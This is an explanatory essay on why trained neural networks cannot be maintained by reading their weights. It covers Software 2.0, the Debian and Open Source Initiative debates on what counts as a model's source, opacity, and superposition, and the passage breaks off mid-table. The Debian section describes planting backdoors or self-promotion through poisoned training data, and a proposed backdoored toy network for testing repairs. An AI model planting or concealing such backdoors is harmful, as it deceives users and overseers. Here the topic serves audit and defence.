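# Trained neural networks as software that no human can maintain by reading it

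## How written code and trained networks are made and changed

A trained neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by working through examples. Such networks detect objects in pictures, handle natural language and play games at a superhuman level. The organisations that run them have to correct and update them like any other program. Programmers usually do that by reading the program and changing the part that is wrong. They cannot do this with a large network, so they retrain it, test it and put ordinary code around it.

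### Source code, binaries and weights

Source code is the text a programmer writes in a language such as Python or C. It consists of explicit instructions, usually with names and comments that help other programmers follow them. A processor cannot run this text, so a program called a compiler translates it into the processor's own instructions and saves them in a file called a binary. (Some languages use an interpreter instead, which carries out the instructions directly.) A binary looks like a long run of numbers, and hardly anybody reads one. This rarely matters, because the source code still exists, and programmers can edit it and compile it again to change the binary.

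A neural network has no source code that a programmer could read to learn how it behaves. It consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, applies a simple fixed operation to the sum and passes on the result. Husom, Nylund and Prillard (2026), in *Wasted large language models*, describe a language model as in essence a set of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds to turn an input into an output. Ordinary code loads the weights and carries out the arithmetic, but the same code could run a network with different weights that does a quite different job.

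Training is the procedure that sets the weights. *Is Machine Learning Software Just Software*, by Mikkonen, Nurminen and colleagues, explains its most common form for programmers. People first collect examples with the right answers, such as photographs labeled with the names of the objects in them. They choose the shape of the network, meaning how many layers it has and how many units are in each. The procedure then runs examples through the network, compares each output with the right answer and adjusts the weights a little so that the two agree better. It repeats these steps many times. People then check the network on examples not used in training. Where there are no right answers to copy, as in chess, the procedure can adjust the weights to earn more reward instead.

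In *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) describe a new programming paradigm in which a program is "learned" from data rather than specified in code. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist, had named programs written in code Software 1.0 and learned programs Software 2.0 in 2017.

Retraining means running the training procedure again to change an existing network's behaviour. A common method is fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing weights on different examples, usually to suit the network to a particular task. Fine-tuning often takes far less data and computing than the original training. It also tends to show results quickly, but Mikkonen and colleagues warn that quick results do not guarantee how the network will eventually behave.

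### Maintenance, and what makes it possible

Maintenance is the work of correcting, adapting and improving a program after people have begun to use it. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering* (2022), requires it for all types of software, whatever technology or tool produced them. The standard applies to data as well as code, and its wording does not exempt neural networks.

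Version 4.0 of SWEBOK, a guide to accepted practice in software engineering, follows the standard in dividing maintenance into kinds. Corrective maintenance repairs problems found after delivery. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program usable when its surroundings change, such as when a new operating system arrives. Perfective maintenance improves a working program, for example by making it faster or easier to maintain. The guide also lists preventive maintenance, which removes faults before they do harm, and additive maintenance, which brings new features. According to the guide, over 80% of maintenance consists of enhancing and adapting software, though outsiders tend to think of it as fixing bugs. IEEE's *Software maintenance*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, puts maintenance at 60% to 80% of a system's lifetime cost.

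Engineers have names for the qualities that make some programs much easier to maintain than others. The definitions here come from ISO/IEC's draft standard *Systems and software engineering* (2026).

- *Analysability*: people can efficiently work out what a proposed change would affect, what caused a failure, or which parts need changing.
- *Modifiability*: people can change the product efficiently without introducing defects or making it worse in other ways.
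- *Testability*: people can design and carry out an objective, feasible test of whether the product meets a requirement.

A program can have one of these qualities without the others. A sealed calculator is easy to test, because anyone can check its sums, but nearly impossible to analyse. Written code is analysable mostly because people can inspect it, meaning they can read it to find out what it does and why without running it. Even for written code, inspection takes a lot of effort. SWEBOK cites research suggesting that a significant portion of maintenance effort goes into understanding the software, often because the people who wrote it have left.

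### Repairing written code

Ko's textbook chapter *Debugging* distinguishes a failure, which is behaviour that breaks the program's requirements, from a defect, which is the fragment of code responsible. Repair involves searching from the failure to the defect.

The programmer first reproduces the failure by finding inputs that cause it every time, then shrinks those inputs. In Ko's example, a program should print the vowels in any text it receives, but given "abcdefg" it prints "a" instead of "ae". Shorter texts fail in the same way, down to "ae" itself, so the consonants are irrelevant and the programmer can rule out much of the code.

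The programmer must then find the responsible lines. They can run the program one instruction at a time until it does something unintended, but this is slow. They can also work backwards from the line that produced the wrong output to the lines that supplied its data, then to the lines that supplied theirs. Ko points out that working backwards is certain to find the defect if the programmer checks every upstream cause. That certainty depends on each line of written code naming the things it uses, which lets a reader follow the chain.

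Before changing the line, a careful programmer checks what else depends on it. SWEBOK calls this impact analysis, and it requires detailed knowledge of how the software fits together. After the change, the programmer runs all the tests, not only the one for the original failure, to catch regressions, which are cases that worked before the change and fail after it. Teaching slides from the University of Washington make "rerun all tests" the final step of every repair. Because any change can cause a regression, IEEE treats an up-to-date collection of tests as a precondition for modifying software safely.

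There is some evidence that developers do worse when they change code they have not read. Ko cites a 2011 study of bug fixes in open-source operating systems by Yin and colleagues, in which developers who had never read the files they were changing made 27% of the incorrect fixes. Ko infers that correct repair depends on understanding the code deeply. That is plausible, but the figure is not enough to establish it, because the share of correct fixes made by such developers is also needed for comparison.

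Parts of this routine work just as well on a neural network. An engineer can reproduce a wrong output, shrink the input that causes it, and run tests after any change. The difficult steps are finding the responsible part and working out what else uses it. According to Mikkonen and colleagues, a network's error has no single location, because the entire training set and the choice of model both affect the result. They ran into this problem while building a tool to suggest missing links between entries in an industrial issue tracker, a database of more than 120,000 reported faults and tasks. When the suggestions were poor, the team could not always tell whether to improve the data, the model or the software around it. Devanbu and colleagues describe the same uncertainty in deep learning generally, where a fault may come from the model or from the dataset behind it.

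Mikkonen and colleagues also examined eight typical features of machine-learning systems, such as their sensitivity to data and their huge range of possible inputs. They judged that all eight make the systems harder to analyse and seven make them harder to test, but only three clearly make them harder to modify. These are the judgements of a few experienced engineers, not measurements, but the difference is believable. Changing a network can be as simple as training it on different data, without touching the surrounding software, but it is hard to know what the change has done.

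### A frost alarm, written and trained

A very small example shows the difference. Suppose a fruit grower has an alarm that sounds when the temperature falls below 2.5 degrees. In written code the whole rule fits on one line:

`if temperature < 2.5: sound_alarm()`

The grower then plants a more tender variety and wants the warning at 3.5 degrees. Updating the program to meet this new need is adaptive maintenance. The programmer finds the line, searches the rest of the program for anything else that relies on the same limit (a heater, perhaps), changes 2.5 to 3.5, and tests a few temperatures on either side. The only number changed is the temperature limit the grower specified.

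A neural network with two units can do the same job. Each unit uses an operation called relu, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative number into zero. So relu(4) is 4 and relu(−4) is 0. For a temperature *t*, the network computes

f(t) = relu(3 − t) − relu(2 − t)

and the alarm sounds when f exceeds 0.5.

At 3 degrees or above, both units give zero, so f is zero. Between 3 and 2 degrees, only the first unit is active, and f equals 3 − t, which rises from 0 to 1 as the air cools. Below 2 degrees, both units are active and grow at the same rate, so their difference stays at 1. Since f equals 0.5 at 2.5 degrees, the network behaves like the line of code, although the number 2.5 does not appear in the network.

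Someone who wants to raise the limit by one degree and knows only that the network contains a 3 and a 2 might reasonably try adding 1 to either number.

| Temperature | f as it stands | f with the 3 changed to 4 | f with the 2 changed to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 (alarm) | 0 |
| 2.4 | 0.6 (alarm) | 1.6 (alarm) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 (alarm) | 2 (alarm) | 0 |
| −5 | 1 (alarm) | 2 (alarm) | 0 |

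Changing the 3 to a 4 works. Between 2 and 4 degrees, f now equals 4 − t, so it exceeds 0.5 below 3.5 degrees, as the grower wanted. The change also makes f level off at 2 instead of 1. This doesn't affect the alarm, but any other program written for values between 0 and 1 could now receive larger ones.

Changing the 2 to 3 makes the two units identical, so they cancel, f is zero at every temperature, and the alarm never sounds. Raising the 2 in small steps would give no warning, because the alarm sounds at the same temperatures with 2.2 or 2.4 and stops sounding altogether at 2.5. Whether this edit is right depends on the other number. If the original 3 is also changed to 4, the alarm sounds below 3.5 degrees and f levels off at 1 as before.

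Training could reach the new limit without anybody working this out. Suppose one example is at 2.8 degrees, where the grower now wants an alarm and the right output is 1. The network gives 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. Only the first unit is active at that temperature, so the procedure raises the first number, say by a tenth of the shortfall, from 3 to 3.08. This raises the alarm limit to 2.58 degrees. The next example is at 0 degrees, where the output is now 1.08. That is slightly too high, so the procedure lowers the first number by 0.008 and raises the second by the same amount. Given enough examples on both sides of 3.5 degrees, steps like these should bring the pair close to 4 and 3. (Real training would also adjust the multipliers inside the units, which are held fixed here.) The engineer supplies the examples and checks the alarm afterwards, without needing to know what either number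 does.

The two-unit network is legible, meaning that a competent person can understand it by inspection with a feasible amount of effort. It has six weights, counting the multipliers, and its graph is easy to draw by hand. Open-weight language models, which anyone may download and run, are far larger. Husom and colleagues put the typical file size at a few gigabytes to several hundred. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a 400-gigabyte file holds 200 billion weights. A person who looked at one every second, without sleeping, would need more than six thousand years to see them all, and would still have to work out how they combine, as the 3 and the 2 do in the two-unit network.

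Owners of trained neural networks can't maintain them by reading, so they have to rely on something else. Some owners of ordinary programs are now in a similar position. Their code is written by coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run, test and change code over many steps with little human help. A competent programmer could read this code, but often nobody does. What replaces reading in each case?

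## The Software 2.0 claim and what counts as a network's source

In November 2017, Karpathy, then head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, argued in an essay called *Software 2.0* that people would maintain neural networks by working on the examples instead of the program. The essay contains no experiments. It describes how programmers make and repair trained networks, then forecasts how far such networks will spread. Nine years later, there is enough evidence to check much of the forecast.

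In Andrej Karpathy's account, a programmer writing C++ picks out, line by line, one of all the programs a computer could run. To train a network, the programmer instead states a goal, such as matching a set of labeled examples or winning at the board game Go, and chooses the network's shape, or architecture. Every possible setting of the weights is a different program, and the training procedure searches among them for one that meets the goal.

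The search is practical because weights can change by tiny amounts. In the frost alarm, the procedure could raise a weight from 3 to 3.08 and get a slightly better alarm. Written code rarely allows this, since changing one character is more likely to break a program than to improve it. Karpathy had also tried setting weights by hand and reported that it was "kind of hard".

He then matched the two kinds of software part by part. The dataset and the architecture together are the source code, training is the compiler, and the finished network is the binary. Programmers don't fix a program by editing its binary, and on this view a network's owners shouldn't expect to fix it by editing its weights. When the network fails in some rare case, they collect more labeled examples of that case and train again. Karpathy expected programming teams to split into one group that would correct and extend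 the datasets and a few conventional programmers who would maintain the training code and the labeling tools. He noticed that the first group had hardly any tools of its own, and suggested an editor that would pick out images with suspicious labels. He also wanted an equivalent of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, that would record changes to the examples.

Vicki Boykis, in *Data ex machina*, objected a month later that this left too much to the machine. She listed six steps in building a network: collecting data, cleaning it, choosing which of its features to use, designing the network, training it and evaluating the result. By her count, the computer could take over only the design and the training. Karpathy had not left people out as completely as she suggested, since somebody has to do the labeling and cleaning he described. She also asked a harder question, which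 was what happens when nobody understands why a network can't tell whether a traffic light is red or green. Karpathy's method is to add more pictures of traffic lights, which may fix the problem without anybody finding out why it occurred. But if the new pictures don't fix it, the team has learned little about what to try next.

Several of the advantages Karpathy listed affect maintenance. A typical network does the same amount of arithmetic and uses the same amount of memory each time it runs, so it is very unlikely to get stuck in an endless loop or slowly use up the computer's memory, as faulty written programs do. An engineer who needs it to run twice as fast can remove half the units in each layer, retrain it and accept slightly worse results. Karpathy also liked that two separately trained networks can be trained further together, so that each adapts to the other. He did not mention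 the drawback that this makes each network depend on details of the other, whereas programmers divide written software into modules partly so that they can repair one without studying the rest.

Karpathy did name some limits. He thought that in many fields people would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. Over 1,000 cases, the first makes 100 mistakes and the second makes 10, which is an obvious reason to pick the second. The choice is less obvious if the 99% was measured on cases unlike those the network will handle in use. He warned that networks can "silently fail", for example by picking up a bias from training data too large to examine properly. Test data collected in the same way is likely to contain the same bias, in which case the accuracy figure won't reveal it. He also mentioned adversarial examples, which are inputs altered,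 often very slightly, to make a network give the wrong answer.

### Where networks replaced written code, and where they did not

Karpathy expected networks to spread in fields where people can test a program's results repeatedly with few resources and where the program is hard to design explicitly. This forecast was narrower than his slogan that AI is "eating software".

Machine translation meets both conditions. Google Translate launched in 2006, and Google's researchers later rebuilt it around a neural network. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (The New York Times, 2016) called this a "gut renovation" of an entire consumer product. Google's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* describes the new system. The company's slides for IWSLT (2017), a translation workshop, contrast the "lots of individual pieces" in the old phrase-based system with a single neural network.

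The slides also describe an early fault and its repair. The translation networks of 2014 had to carry all the information about a sentence in one internal state, and they broke down on long sentences. Researchers then added attention, a mechanism that lets the network look back at the states it passed through while reading the sentence, and quality no longer depended on length. This repair changed the architecture, which is the part of Karpathy's "source code" that people still write themselves. Training on more long sentences might not have fixed the fault.

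Translation is weak evidence for the forecast, though. Google had already switched when Karpathy wrote the essay, and he used translation as one of his examples. The old system was also statistical, as he noted, so much of its behaviour already came from data rather than hand-written rules.

Tesla's driving software is a better test, because much of the replacement came later. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy recalled that the company's Autopilot system once contained a lot of C++ code, with neural networks handling image recognition. As the networks grew, his team deleted C++ code. One job the networks took over was combining images from the different cameras, including images from a moment earlier, into one picture of the surroundings.

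Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, later demonstrated version 12 of the driving software. According to InsideEVs, he said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had "basically none of that", with no line of code defining a roundabout. The count is Tesla's own, and Musk gave it while promoting the product. The change also reached customers in stages. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla moved city driving to a network early in 2024 but kept written rules for other driving until the end of September. Still, the shift from written code to networks is clear, and Karpathy had forecast it.

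At one intersection in the same demonstration, the car slowed for a stop sign but rolled over the painted line before continuing. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that, according to the company's data, only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop. If the network learned from drivers like these, it learned the rolling stop from them. A programmer could have looked for the rule about stop signs in version 11, but to correct version 12, someone would have to find or create examples of drivers who stop properly and give them enough influence in training to outweigh the rest.

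Most conventional software has not changed in this way. In *Karpathy*, a reply to the 2025 talk, Trencseni (2025) points out that people still write the logic of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), the Chrome browser, Microsoft Word and big-budget video games. He manages a data science team and says most problems even there call for older, simpler statistical methods, because few companies have the large, specialised datasets a network needs. He offers no measurements, but his examples are easy to check. He also reports an engineer's suggestion that networks spread only where data is abundant and nobody can write a formal specification.

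That is close to what Karpathy himself wrote in 2017. Translation, speech recognition, driving and, more recently, weather forecasting all fit the description. A bank transfer doesn't, because a programmer can specify exactly how to take a sum from one account and add the same sum to another, and a bank would have no use for a network that did this correctly 99% of the time. Karpathy's prediction has held up reasonably well within the conditions he stated, though the slogan is much broader than the prediction.

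### Software 3.0, and networks that write code

By 2025 Karpathy had added a third category, Software 3.0. Most networks in 2017 did one fixed job, such as naming the object in a picture. A large language model does whatever job its user describes, so Karpathy now counts that description, or prompt, as a program. In his example, a programmer who wants to determine whether a piece of text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion can write Python code, train a network on labeled examples, or ask a language model in English. He advised people entering the industry to learn all three because each has strengths and weaknesses. According to Trencseni, Karpathy explained in an online discussion of the talk that his version numbers are categories, not a ranking, and that the three kinds of software can coexist.

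Language models have replaced some written code outright. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, describes building MenuGen, an app that read the dish names from a photograph of a restaurant menu, generated a picture of each dish and displayed the results. He later saw someone get the same result without any of his code, by giving the photograph to Google's Gemini model and asking it to add the pictures.

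In 2017 Karpathy expected trained networks to replace conventional code, but he did not forecast the larger change, which was that they also began to write it. In mid-2025 Trencseni called this "Software 1.5" and cited Google's statement from nine months earlier that AI generated 25% of its code. Karpathy dates his own turning point to December 2025, when the code he got from the latest models "just came out fine" and he could not remember when he had last corrected any.

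His old conditions help explain why this happened. In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) republished, Karpathy restated them as "verifiability", roughly the extent to which an AI system can practise a task. The system must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts, and receive a score for each. Programming suits this well because a computer can run a program and automatically check whether it passes its tests. The essay's conditions therefore covered programming too, although Karpathy did not draw that conclusion at the time.

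Code written this way is still Software 1.0, which programmers can read. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system based on Linux, voted in August 2026 on whether its contributors may use AI in their work. The options in its *General Resolution* (2026) ranged from a complete ban to rules requiring contributors to understand whatever they submit. The developers rejected the ban and left disclosure of AI use voluntary, an outcome that Help Net Security observes relies entirely on human review (*Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*). Review is at least possible for such code because the contributor hands over its source. Debian had found it much harder to say what the source of a neural network is.

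### Whether a network can be rebuilt from its data

If the dataset and architecture are a network's source code, anyone who has them should be able to train the network again after losing the weights, just as programmers routinely rebuild binaries from source code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, doubts that the comparison holds. In its FAQ on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, it notes that people can reliably rebuild the Linux kernel from its source code, whereas even the creators of a modern AI system find its training hard to repeat.

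One obstacle to rebuilding a model from source is cost. In January 2025, a contributor preparing llama.cpp, a program for running language models, for inclusion in Debian needed a model to test it with. The contributor wrote to the Debian mailing list, in *Full open source datasets for testing and benchmarking?* (2025), that the project had no reasonable way to rebuild one from source, because even a fairly trivial model would take dozens of hours on a GPU, the kind of processor used for training. A large company can easily afford that, but it is a serious expense for volunteers. Almost no one except a few companies can afford to train the biggest models.

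Randomness is another obstacle. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. When many processors share the work, they may also add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding slightly. If engineers record the starting weights and the order of the examples, retraining a small network on a single machine will usually give the same result. Reproducing a large training run is much harder.

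If the examples record only whether the frost alarm should sound, two training runs with different random starts could produce different weights and exactly the same alarm. With the first number at 3, the alarm sounds below 2.5 degrees whether the second number is 2, 1 or anything else below 2.5. But the networks are not interchangeable. At 0 degrees, f is 1 in the network whose second number is 2, and 2 in the network whose second number is 1, so another program that uses f would receive a different value. Networks with billions of weights can differ in far more ways. Two versions might pass every test their owner has and still disagree on inputs that nobody tested, so the owner has to test a rebuilt network as if it were new.

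Sometimes the training data no longer exists. Debian's developers discussed gnubg, a backgammon program that relies on trained networks. One of them wrote to the Debian mailing list (2025) that some developers probably discard their training data because they would start over if they wanted to retrain. They treat at least part of it like the temporary files a compiler leaves behind, and nobody would treat source code that way.

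In other cases the data exists but its owner is not allowed to share it. The Open Source Initiative lists medical records, copyrighted material and Indigenous knowledge with its own legal protections as examples. Public data can also disappear when web pages move or are taken down. A hospital that receives a medical model without the patients' records could use a description of them to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients and train a comparable network, though not the same one.

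None of this matters much to someone who only wants to keep a network running, since weights are easy to copy and back up. But changing the network in a way that depends on how it was made, such as retraining it without a particular group of examples, requires the training data. For that kind of change, the data serves as the source code.

Fine-tuning fits the comparison between training and compiling less well. A compiler doesn't use the previous binary, whereas fine-tuning starts from the weights that earlier training produced. A developer who wants to adapt a language model to legal documents needs those weights and some legal documents, but usually doesn't need the billions of words in the original training data. For this developer, the weights are already in a form that people can modify.

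### The preferred form for making changes

Free-software licences have long included a test for what counts as source code. The GNU General Public License, as quoted by All Things Open, defines it as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". Under this definition, a company that releases only a binary, or deliberately scrambled code, has not shared its source. If its own programmers work on a readable version, the company must release that version. The preferred form is rarely in doubt for written code, but for a neural network it depends on the modification being made.

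The Open Source Initiative concluded that no single item is enough. Its definition of open-source AI requires three things:

- the weights;
- the complete code used to prepare the data and to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

The organisation says that developers must share any data they legally can. For the rest, they can say where to get it or, if it is confidential, describe it. "Substantially equivalent" is a lower standard than programmers expect of a rebuilt binary, but it is realistic, given how much two training runs can differ. The organisation adds that its older definition for ordinary software does not require exact rebuilding either.

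The Open Source Initiative defends the exemption for confidential data partly because the volunteers who helped write the definition judged that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a system than the data itself. It also expects that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems that can be trained on fully open data. Even with the exemption, Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed when volunteers tested the definition, while Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed.

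The Open Source Initiative is firmer about models released as weights alone. It argues that without the training code and details of the data, outsiders can't find out when or where a bias entered, and their contributions amount to "superficial fine-tuning". This argument is in slight tension with the exemption for confidential records, because someone looking for the source of a bias in those records has only the developer's description to go on, and the developer may not know about the bias.

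Debian took up the question in April 2025. Only software that meets the project's guidelines on free software may enter the section of its archive called "main". Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed a rule in Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) that a model released under a free licence, but without its original training data or training program, would not meet the guidelines and could not enter "main". Eight other developers supported putting the proposal to a vote.

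Some people questioned whether the guidelines should treat weights as software at all, since an operating system also includes fonts, icons and sound files, often without the originals that their designers worked on. In *Back to basics*, jzb (2025), an editor at the Linux news site LWN, replied that a model performs a task. A speech-to-text program gives very different results with different models, and somebody could train a model to leave out certain words. In the same discussion, acarno (2025) pointed out that an email program works just as well with a different icon, whereas a program built around a network can't do its job without the weights. Another reader objected that changing a font can turn the letter A into a blob. The distinction still seems sound, because the program displaying the blob behaves as before.

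Opponents of Zhou's rule based their case mainly on fine-tuning. One of them told the Debian mailing list (2025) that recreating a language model requires its original training data but modifying it does not, and that a programmer on a desert island would be better off with the weights than without them. The reply was that having any proprietary program is also more useful than not having it, but Debian does not accept software into "main" on those grounds. According to another message to the list (2025), users would get the models anyway, probably through automatic downloads, so excluding them would protect nobody and inconvenience people who are content with fine-tuning. According to the proposal's own appendix, on the Debian website, hardly any useful model could have entered "main" under the rule. The appendix also says that one person could write a program such as the text editor Emacs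 in the early days of free software, but individuals and volunteer projects can't easily train a large model.

The fullest statement of the other side came from Russ Allbery, a Debian developer, in a message to the Debian mailing list (2025). He accepts that weights are enough for some modifications, but not for all. He also thinks source code should let people audit software and see how it was made, and weights don't show how people labeled the data or what else the developers decided. His main practical worry is tampering. Someone who controls a small part of the training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the network respond in a chosen way to certain inputs, and a company might train its model to praise its own products. Finding such things in a huge dataset would be difficult, but Allbery expects people to build tools for it. They could then remove the offending examples and, at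 least for smaller models, retrain the network. With only the weights, they would have to work backwards from the network's behaviour, which he considers far harder.

The two sides mostly had different kinds of maintenance in mind. Fine-tuning serves people who want to adapt or improve a network. By SWEBOK's figures, such work makes up more than 80% of maintenance, though that proportion comes from written software and may not apply to networks. Allbery was concerned with correcting faults that someone may have hidden on purpose. Such repairs may be rare, but there is good reason to plan for them in an operating system that distributes software to many users. Under the "preferred form" test, weights are a reasonable choice of source for people adapting or improving a network, but a poor choice for people correcting hidden faults.

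Debian did not settle the matter. Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025, explaining in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), posted to the Debian mailing list, that the community was not ready to vote. People who favoured other options had not had enough time to write them up, and nobody had checked which packages in the archive the rule would affect.

He also planned a demonstration. He would train a toy network containing a backdoor, using a Raspberry Pi (a small, very cheap computer) and only software and data already in "main". Then he would ask those who regard weights as the preferred form to repair the network by changing the numbers. They could fairly answer that they would fine-tune it on corrected examples rather than edit the numbers by hand. But to choose those examples, they would need to know which inputs trigger the backdoor, and they could search for those inputs only in the network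 itself.

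## Why weights cannot be read like code, and what researchers can read

Anyone who took up Zhou's challenge would have a file containing every weight in the toy network, unencrypted. If somebody hid a backdoor in a written program of similar size, a competent programmer could probably find the lines responsible by reading the program. The same programmer would most likely fail to find a backdoor in the network by reading its weights. Several obstacles could explain this, and they don't all have the same remedy.

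### Secrecy, skill and size

In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell described three forms of opacity in machine learning. An organisation may keep a system secret. The people the system affects may lack the skill to read code. Or the system may work in a way that doesn't match how people reason, so that even an expert with full access can't follow it. Publishing the system ends the secrecy, and hiring or training someone provides the missing skill. Neither step would help with Zhou's network, which he planned to build entirely from public material. Nor do they help the companies that train large language models, since those companies already own the weights and employ the experts.

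Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process *epistemically opaque* to someone at a given time if they don't know everything relevant about it. It is *essentially* opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know everything relevant. He was writing about computer simulations, which carry out so many steps so quickly that no person or group could check them all.

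Taken strictly, this makes almost every program opaque, since nobody follows the billions of instructions a word processor carries out in a minute. But Humphreys allows what is relevant to vary. One mathematician may need a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to include. A programmer repairing a fault needs to know only the parts of the program that caused it and the parts that depend on them. Another philosopher, Claus Beisbart, treats opacity as a matter of degree, so that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why it produces its results. This version suits maintenance better, because an owner can weigh the effort of understanding a network against the cost of retraining it.

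Anders Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to find out which properties of a network cause the difficulty. He considered five that other writers had blamed:

- *Size*: a network has an overwhelming number of weights.
- *Continuity*: it works with values such as 0.37, not only with categories such as yes and no.
- *Nonlinearity*: its output does not simply rise or fall in proportion to its inputs.
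- *Instrumentality*: nobody decided in advance what its inner units stand for.
- *Incrementality*: training works through small batches of examples, in some particular order.

He also distinguished two ways a network can be opaque to an expert who inspects it. It is *inference-opaque* if the expert can't say why, in general, the network gives a certain output for a certain input, and *training-opaque* if the expert can't say how the training data produced the weights.

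Søgaard's test is to take a model that experts consider easy to understand, add one of the five properties and see whether they can still follow it. One of his starting points is a small decision tree, which is a flowchart of simple questions. A tree with continuous values is still easy to follow, since it can ask whether someone is above a certain height and older than 15. Nonlinearity doesn't make a model opaque either. Søgaard compares relu, the operation in the frost alarm, to a simple tax system with a threshold, and shows that a reader can work through two such steps in a row by hand. A unit that combines several inputs is no harder to understand than the idea of mass, which combines volume and density. But no reader could follow a tree with a million nested questions, even though each question is simple. He concludes that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque.

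Training-opacity has a different source, and even a network with two weights can have it. The final weights may depend on the order of the training examples, which people don't usually record. The frost alarm's two weights, for instance, don't show the steps that led to them. Søgaard doesn't count a network as training-opaque if training is certain to end at the same weights whatever the order. Training-opacity matters to an owner who wants to know which examples taught a car to roll through stop signs. Some methods trace an output back to particular training examples, but Søgaard considers them generally unreliable.

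Søgaard says that size is a sufficient cause of inference-opacity, but that he can't prove it is the only one. He offers the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque, and the two-unit frost alarm fits it. His definition is rather strict for maintenance, though, since it requires an explanation of the model's behaviour in general. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, more than anyone can hold in mind, yet programmers repair it by reading it. Something besides size must determine which large programs people can repair this way.

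### A long formula, a stripped binary, a tangled program and an AI reader

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a linear formula that multiplies each of 10,000 facts about an applicant by its own coefficient and adds up the results. Nobody can take in the whole formula, and Søgaard would call it opaque. He says an analyst who went through the coefficients one by one to pick out the important ones would often fail to explain the decision, because no small group of them accounts for it.

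John Zerilli, whom Søgaard quotes, would call this formula *intelligible* but not *fathomable*, meaning that a person can inspect it piece by piece but can't contemplate it all at once. Søgaard objects that Zerilli makes intelligibility depend on linearity, when many nonlinear rules are easy to understand, such as one that outputs "confident" whenever a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The objection is fair, but the idea of piece-by-piece inspection is useful even without the link to linearity.

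If the bank's formula scores nurses too low, an analyst can find the coefficient for that occupation and raise it by 5. The analyst knows without running a test that every nurse's score will rise by 5 and nobody else's will change. But when two facts nearly always occur together, such as living in a town and having its postcode, the formula may give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one. Those coefficients make sense only together, like the 3 and the 2 in the frost alarm.

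A stripped binary is a compiled program whose developer has removed the function names and other labels. Reading one takes a lot of time and skill. But a programmer wrote the original as functions that call one another, with loops and comparisons, and the compiler preserved much of that structure. Specialists in reverse engineering can recover a good part of it with tools that turn machine instructions back into something like source code. The developer could also make the program readable by publishing the source. Nobody can do that for a neural network, because no readable version ever existed.

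Some human-written programs are nearly impossible to follow even with the source code. In *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* (2015), a reply to Humphreys, Julian Newman argues that large software becomes opaque because its developers fail to divide it into manageable components, not because of its size. Nobody can check every path through a large program, but good design makes this unnecessary. He cites a study of a large, long-lived system in which defects that crossed component boundaries took more than 20 times as many changes to correct as defects inside one component, and were 6 to 8 times more likely to persist from one release to the next. These figures come from a single system, but the differences are large enough to suggest that clear boundaries save a great deal of work.

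Newman's remedy is hard to apply to a neural network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve the output, without any requirement to keep each job in one place or limit what one part passes to another. The result resembles what Newman calls a kludge, a badly understood piece of program that is hard to maintain or extend. Programmers can, with effort, reorganise a tangled program because they can work out what each piece is for, but finding the pieces of a neural network is still an unsolved problem.

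An AI system might be better than a person at understanding a network's weights. Humphreys defines opacity relative to whoever is trying to know, so the same network could be opaque to a human but not to an AI. The AI would have to work out what the weights do in combination. Going through every weight quickly explains nothing by itself, since the computer running the network already does that. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, by Alvarado (2021), argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the knower's limits. If so, a more capable reader might not remove it.

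Suppose an AI reader did succeed with Zhou's network. If it reported that a certain input pattern triggers the backdoor, anybody could test the pattern without understanding how the AI system found it. But a few trial inputs couldn't confirm a report that the network had no backdoor, and nobody could check that report against the weights by hand. An AI reader could therefore help people repair a network they still couldn't read, though they would have to take some of its findings on trust.

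### Why one unit does several jobs

Researchers once had some reason to hope that each unit in a network would deal with a single subject, as each coefficient in the bank's formula does. In 2015, Karpathy and his colleagues examined networks trained on text and found individual units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts this work in its survey of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that studies a network's internal workings and relates them to its behaviour.

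Researchers also found units with clear meanings in networks that process images. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes a unit that responded to cars based partly on whether wheel-detecting units were active for the area below. When his colleagues looked inside language models, they found a few units with a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. They explain this by *superposition*, in which the model stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across several units, so that every unit belongs to many patterns.

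A small weather station shows how this can work. Suppose a network has to pass on news of three events (frost, strong wind and hail) through only two units, whose outputs may be negative. Call the outputs *a* and *b*. Each event sets them to a different pair of values, and later parts of the network recover the three events with these sums:

- frost = a
- wind = 0.87b − 0.5a
- hail = −0.87b − 0.5a

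| What happens | a | b | Frost | Wind | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
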